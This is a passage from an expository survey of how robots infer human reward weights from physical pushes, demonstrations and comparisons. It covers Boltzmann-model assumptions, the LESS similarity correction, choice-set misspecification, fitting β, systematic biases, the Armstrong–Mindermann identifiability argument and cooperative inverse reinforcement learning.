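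Almost every method assumes that the person's weights stay fixed, but a person might want the mug low while it is full and stop caring about its height once it is empty. If ten similar pushes have built up a Bayesian robot's belief, it takes about ten opposite pushes to undo it, and the directional method can never recover weights it has discarded. The Kalman filter does allow the weights to drift. The timing methods also assume a fixed standard for intervening, although people seem to correct competent robots earlier.

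Most methods assume that the person isn't thinking about how the robot learns. Someone who finds the robot slow to respond may push it further than they want it to go, and the robot will then infer a stronger preference than they have.

In this table, "yes" means that the method or its derivation relies on the assumption.

| Method | Intentional act | Better options likelier | Known cost of effort | Independent inputs | Fixed weights | Person ignores the learning |
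|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push rule | Yes | Yes | In the derivation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence-weighted rule | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kalman filter | Yes | No, errors are Gaussian | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint reading of corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coactive learning | No | Enough improvement on average | No | No | Yes | No |
| Directional corrections | Yes | Right direction only | No | No | Yes | No |
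| EIL | Yes | No, uses a threshold | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MILE | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preference comparisons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coactive learning makes the fewest of these assumptions, but its guarantee is also weaker, since it bounds lost reward without identifying the weights. MILE is marked "partly" because its model includes what the person expects the robot to do next but not how the person expects it to learn.

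### Similar options distort the probabilities

The Boltzmann formula came from the study of choices among distinct options, but trajectories can be nearly identical. Suppose the running example has a fourth path with the same feature counts as the close path. At θ̂ = (0, 0), the average feature counts become (0.6, 0.625), and a maximum-entropy learner that sees the intended path computes a difference of (0, −0.225), compared with (0.067, −0.133) for three paths. Adding the duplicate removes the evidence about height and strengthens the apparent dislike of closeness, although the person did nothing differently. The push rule avoids this problem because it subtracts only the planned path's feature counts.

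*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's choices show this effect. The 80 participants, recruited online, chose routes on a grid with an obstacle. The control condition had two equally good routes, one on the left and one on the right, and a bad route through the obstacle that served as an attention check. The other condition added two more good routes on the right, similar to the existing one. Three people failed the attention check.

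In the control condition, 47.5 per cent of people went left. The Boltzmann model predicts from this figure that 23 per cent will go left when there are three routes on the right. In fact, 41 per cent did, which is significantly different from the prediction (p < 0.05).

The researchers' own model, LESS, divides the exponentiated reward of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

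p(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / ∫ s(Φ(ξ), Φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

The similarity s is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two feature counts. The three routes on the right then count as roughly one option, so LESS predicts that 47.5 per cent of people will still go left. The observed share did not differ significantly from this prediction (p = 0.4).

The sample was small, with 40 people in the control condition and 37 in the other. The test treated the 47.5 per cent as exact, although it is an estimate. A rough calculation that allows for error in both groups puts the observed share about 1.8 standard errors above the Boltzmann prediction, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and choice theorists had known about the problem with duplicates for decades.

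Bobu and colleagues also examined robot learning. A Boltzmann learner infers too little from a demonstration in a crowded region of feature space, because the demonstration has many close alternatives, and too much from one in a sparse region. In their experiment, twelve people demonstrated three tasks on a seven-joint arm. The robot couldn't list every alternative to a demonstration, so it used random samples of them. On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model between samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no significant difference at 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. These tests measured agreement between samples rather than accuracy, because the participants' true weights were unknown.

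### When the robot imagines the wrong options

A robot can also assume that a person had options they didn't have. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging.

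A simulation of this kind of error used four grid worlds, where a path could cross lava on the way to a goal. The simulated person picked the best demonstration from their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The table gives the mean regret relative to a robot that knew the correct set, so a negative value means the error helped on average.

| Robot's choice set compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
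|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour. A few extreme cases, with regret as high as 24.7, account for the large mean in the last row.

Those cases arise when the person's choice is the worst in the set of options the robot assumes they had. In the running example, suppose the person is too weak to push the mug further than the intended path, so they can only push it that far or do nothing. The robot leaves out doing nothing, because the person did push, and assumes they could have reached either the intended path or the close one. It infers that they prefer the intended path to the close path, with ΔΦ = (−0.2, −0.5). One comparison step from zero, with α = 0.5 and β =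 1, gives weights of (−0.05, −0.125). Under these weights the planned path is the best of the three, so the robot immediately returns to the path the person just pushed it away from.

Freedman and colleagues prove that choice-set errors cause no regret on average if the robot's and the person's sets are as likely to occur the other way round and the person would make the same choice from either. This covers random errors, but real errors are likely to be systematic, as the weak person's are. In a further test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The regret was 0.666.

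They suggest that designers err towards a large choice set, because this makes the worst case less likely. The advice is sensible, but it makes the robot's inference worse when the set includes options the person couldn't reach. If the weak person really has the rival weights, a robot that adds the close path to their options assigns those weights a probability of only 10 per cent.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

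Many researchers set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of input. Ghosal and colleagues tested this practice with simulated demonstrations, comparisons and stops in grid worlds. When the simulated people were very noisy, assuming β = 1 gave much worse results than fitting β to 20 calibration answers, and the fitted value did about as well as the true one.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, their true weights fit the data as well as any others whatever the value of β, so a low value only makes the robot more cautious. If they make a mistake, the probability of that choice under their true weights falls exponentially as β rises. When someone accidentally picks the planned path over the one they intended, for example, that probability is 45 per cent at β = 1, 12 per cent at β = 10 and under 0.005 per cent at β = 50.

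The best type of feedback to request also depends on β. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative early on and comparisons later, and Bıyık and colleagues recommend the same order. But in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations gave the most information when people were reliable, and comparisons gave more when people were unreliable, even with the same β for both types of feedback. A noisy person choosing among thousands of possible demonstrations will often give an uninformative one, whereas the robot can choose a comparison in which either answer is informative.

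Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which kind of input to request. The study supports separate values of β, but it was very small, included no physical corrections, and used an interface designed to make demonstrations harder than comparisons.

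### Systematic errors can help or mislead

Fitting β accounts for how often people make mistakes but not which ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several systematic biases by changing one part of the equation that defines optimal planning. Short-sighted people ignored distant rewards, optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and others responded unevenly to gains and losses.

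Many biased people were easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, provided that the robot knew the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Identifying the reward completely would take 1.386 nats of information. The far-sighted driver's behaviour provided 0.004 nats, and the short-sighted driver's provided 0.696.

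Ordinary noise in a person's choices can also help the robot infer the reward when it knows β. Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can identify the reward completely in cases where perfectly rational behaviour gives no information about it. Their result applies to the person's whole pattern of choices, which a robot would need many observations to estimate.

When the robot wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its reward estimate could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. Knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough to produce a better estimate.

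Ghosal and colleagues simulated some of the same biases and found that fitting β helped with short-sightedness but not with optimism. The two results are compatible. A fitted β can fall when the model explains behaviour badly, and as β approaches zero the robot keeps its prior. With β fixed at 10, the robot has to learn from that behaviour anyway. A low β limits the harm from misinterpreting behaviour, but it doesn't recover the information in the bias.

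All the biased people in these experiments were simulated. Two recent studies of real corrections, *Q-OIL* and one by Wang and colleagues, cast doubt on simple models of when people intervene. But neither fitted β to the corrections, so they do not show how much reward a robot would lose by assuming that people's pushes are Boltzmann-rational.

### Whether behaviour can separate preferences from mistakes

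Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a robot can never learn both people's preferences and their biases from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The robot sees only π, and for any reward function, some planner turns it into π.

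Someone who always pushes the mug down may want it low and know how to get it there, may want it high and reliably do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing and push it down out of reflex. All three explanations predict the same pushes in every environment, so observing the person in more environments doesn't show which one is correct.

The Boltzmann formula has a small version of this problem because choices determine only the product βθ. The weights (−0.5, 0) with β = −10 give the same product as (0.5, 0) with β = 10. The robot's designer has required β to be positive, so the robot infers that the person wants the mug low.

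When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning a planner and reward into their opposites takes only a few extra instructions, so the person who wants the mug high and always errs is about as simple to describe as the competent one. The reflex description is simpler still, since it needs only the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic account of human biases needs a long program, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and the conclusion holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

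"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the robot needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

In practice, modest assumptions still help a lot. Requiring β to be positive rules out a person who favors actions with lower reward, and limiting the reward to a short list of features rules out many strange reward functions. Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of the person's bias was often good enough. Combining types of feedback can also help. If the designer assumes that people answer simple comparisons fairly reliably, the robot can use those answers to learn what errors they make when they push it. Calibration works similarly, but assumes that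 people try to follow the reward they have been given.

The theorem still holds, because someone could in principle answer questions as perversely as they push. But a designer has little reason to worry about such a person. A more realistic problem is someone who drags the mug inwards with every push. They may want it closer or may be clumsy, and more pushes of the same kind will never show which. Asking them to compare two paths at the same height could, if the robot treats the answer as reliable.

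### When the person is teaching

All the models so far assume that the person acts to get a better path, and the robot learns from those actions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the person also knows that the robot is learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without making either a separate goal.

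In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52 and the robot starts with every value equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, about 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, those items are worth only 1.00, but the robot can take the choice as a sign that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

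Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot assumes the expert is behaving this way. In a navigation example with two points of high reward, the expert's path goes to only one, and the robot learns about little else. An instructive path visits both and gives the robot a better estimate of the reward.

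They also show that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP in which the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. However, each action in this POMDP specifies what the human would do for every possible θ. With three possible pushes and ten candidate rewards, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows θ. Its method also allows the human to be less than fully rational. In the larger problems that the method made solvable, the simulated human taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the human's behaviour as teaching.

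A robot that expects teaching can draw the wrong conclusion when the person isn't teaching. In the earlier example with the true and rival weights, let β = 10 and let all three paths be available for a demonstration. Someone who has the true weights and isn't teaching will choose the close path 71 per cent of the time, because it is the best one. A teacher with the same weights would tend to avoid it, since it might suggest that they want the mug beside them. Suppose the robot expects a teacher who chooses each path in proportion to how strongly it would persuade an ordinary learner of their real weights. After seeing the close path, this robot becomes 81 per cent sure of the rival weights, while a robot that expects no teaching is only 58 per cent sure of them.

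The opposite error happens when a teacher demonstrates the intended path to avoid that misunderstanding. A maximum-entropy learner treats the path as a sample of what the teacher likes, and its first step gives closeness to the person a weight of −0.067. The robot has then learned that the teacher dislikes closeness, when the teacher was trying to convey indifference to it.

People who use pushes to teach a robot will most likely exaggerate them. In the one-dimensional example, a person with a weight of 0.4 who thinks the robot is slow to learn might push twice as far as they otherwise would. If the robot assumes the push is not exaggerated, it infers a weight of 0.8. If the robot assumes people exaggerate by a factor of two and this person does not, it infers 0.2.

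The best pair of strategies in CIRL assumes that the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly before the game begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real robot would have to deal with the coordination problem. Someone who grabs a robot's arm for the first time has no prior agreement with it about what a push means, and may change how they push as they see how it responds.
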